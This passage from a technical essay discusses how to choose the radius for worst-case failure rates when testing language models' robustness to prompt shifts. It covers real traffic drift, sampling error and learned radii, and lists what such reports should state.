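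Using a per-text limit as the radius, which limits only the average change, inflates the failure rate here too. In the example, if people accept changes of up to 0.10 in cosine distance, the failure rate within that limit is 40%. A radius of 0.10 gives 53.1% because it also allows 131 prompts to be turned into different requests. With a limit of 40 edits, the same mistake raises the rate from 40% to 86.5%.

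### Radii from real traffic

A tester can measure how far real prompts have shifted rather than judge individual changes. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, did this with WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, a score computed from embeddings that is near 1 for similar collections and near 0 for very different ones.

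Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96. Earlier and later prompts scored 0.54 on average, groups of users who differed in when they joined or how much they wrote scored 0.61, and prompts from different places scored 0.05. The shift over time grew with the gap between the samples.

A larger distance did not always mean worse performance. Seegmiller and Preum trained small models on one sample of prompts and answers, then compared each with a model trained on data like the test prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers. The model trained on mismatched data lost 44% of comparisons when the shift was over time and 87% when it was between user groups, even though the user groups were slightly closer together by MAUVE than the time periods were.

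Part of this difference may come from the design of the tests. In the tests over time, both training sets included prompts from the early months, while in the tests between groups, the training sets came from separate groups. The loss rates also measure how useful the training data were, not how often a fixed model fails. They still give a reason to doubt that a single distance between two collections can predict the harm.

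A Wasserstein radius also needs the random samples as a baseline, because two samples from the same traffic are never at distance zero. Suppose that two random halves of one month's prompts are 0.25 apart in cosine distance and that two different months are 0.27 apart. In the example, a radius of 0.27 gives a worst-case failure rate of 87.1%, mostly because it allows prompts to be turned into different requests. A radius of 0.02, the difference between the two distances, gives 25.5%. But that difference is a rough estimate of the real shift, and a ball of radius 0.02 around the tested prompts would not contain the later sample.

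A radius based on past drift assumes that future drift will be similar. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) explicitly assumes that the next period's distribution is not too far from the earlier ones. The paper also notes that if the average follows a random walk, its expected movement over $T$ periods grows like $\sqrt T$, not $T$. If traffic moves 0.01 a month, the radius for four months ahead would be 0.02 under a random walk and 0.04 under steady movement in one direction. In the example, the worst-case failure rates at these radii are 25.5% and 41.1%, respectively. Neither radius allows for a sudden change, such as a new product that brings in different users.

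### Radii from sampling error

In the statistical theory, the radius is usually chosen to cover sampling error, so it does not allow for later changes in what users write. Blanchet and colleagues call it pessimistic to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution, because this ignores the loss the decision-maker cares about. The alternatives they discuss, such as cross-validation, are ways to choose a radius for training a model that makes good decisions, so they don't help much with measuring the failure rate of a model that is already trained.

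Guarantees also depend on facts that testers rarely know. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies a simpler problem, setting a threshold that most future scores will stay below. The radius for which it proves a guarantee depends on a lower bound on the probability density, which is usually unknown. Among the four radii tested in simulations with $K$ samples, $1/\sqrt K$ was large enough for uniformly distributed scores, but normally distributed scores needed $4/\sqrt K$.

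According to the paper, when a tester tunes the radius by hand, the guarantee still covers every distribution in the ball but no longer covers the true one with a known probability. Likewise, if the transport cost of the shift is no more than a hand-picked radius, the failure rate is no higher than the reported worst case, provided the distances to failure are exact or too low.

Standard formulas for sampling error also assume independent samples. Yadav and Mehra point out that market returns violate this assumption because volatile days cluster, so they calibrate the radius with a bootstrap that keeps the dependence between days. Prompts cluster too. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often reuse the same template. A tester who estimates sampling error by resampling should therefore draw all of a user's prompts together, not single prompts.

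Another option is to learn the radius from many earlier tasks and check it on new ones, as *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) does. For data with several dimensions, the paper uses an approximate distance on 64 points to check whether the ball contains the true distribution, and calls the result "proxy containment". Sentence embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a similar check on prompts would also be approximate.

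### What to report with a worst-case rate

A worst-case failure rate means little without the following information:

- The transport cost, including every change that it makes free or impossible. As Dong notes, the whole set of distributions defines the shift that a method protects against, and the radius is only one part of it.
- The units. Edits may be characters, words or tokens, and embedding distances may be squared. No general formula converts one unit into another. Huang and colleagues point out, for example, that Text-CRS, a certificate that limits movement in word-embedding space, does not translate directly into a number of edits.
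- The encoder's name and version, and how the tester prepared the text. Tacheny had to put a fixed prefix before each text for e5-base-v2, and embedded longer texts one sentence at a time before averaging. Either choice can change the distances.
- The texts searched. If the tester in the example had tried only typing errors and different requests, the rate at a cosine radius of 0.02 would have been 13.1% instead of 25.5%, and the judged rate would have been 10% instead of 40%.
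- The label rule, meaning whether the tester kept the old answer or worked out the correct answer for each altered prompt.
- How the tester chose the radius, including the reference change, the human ratings or the dates of the two traffic samples.

If the model chooses its words at random, the report should also state how many times the tester ran each prompt, because repeating a prompt can produce a failure even when its text doesn't change. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample several replies to the original prompt and several to the altered one, then test whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Their test detects a change in the replies but not which replies are right, so the tester still has to grade them.

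Publishing each prompt's distance to failure along with the rate would help most. Anyone could then sort the distances and compute the worst-case rate at any radius. If the failing texts were public too, they could also recompute the distances under a second cost. A complete statement for the example might read: "The worst-case failure rate is 15.5% at a radius of 0.010 in cosine distance, which is the cost of paraphrasing 10% of the prompts. We searched typing errors, paraphrases and different requests, and graded every altered prompt against its own correct answer." The name and version of the encoder would follow.
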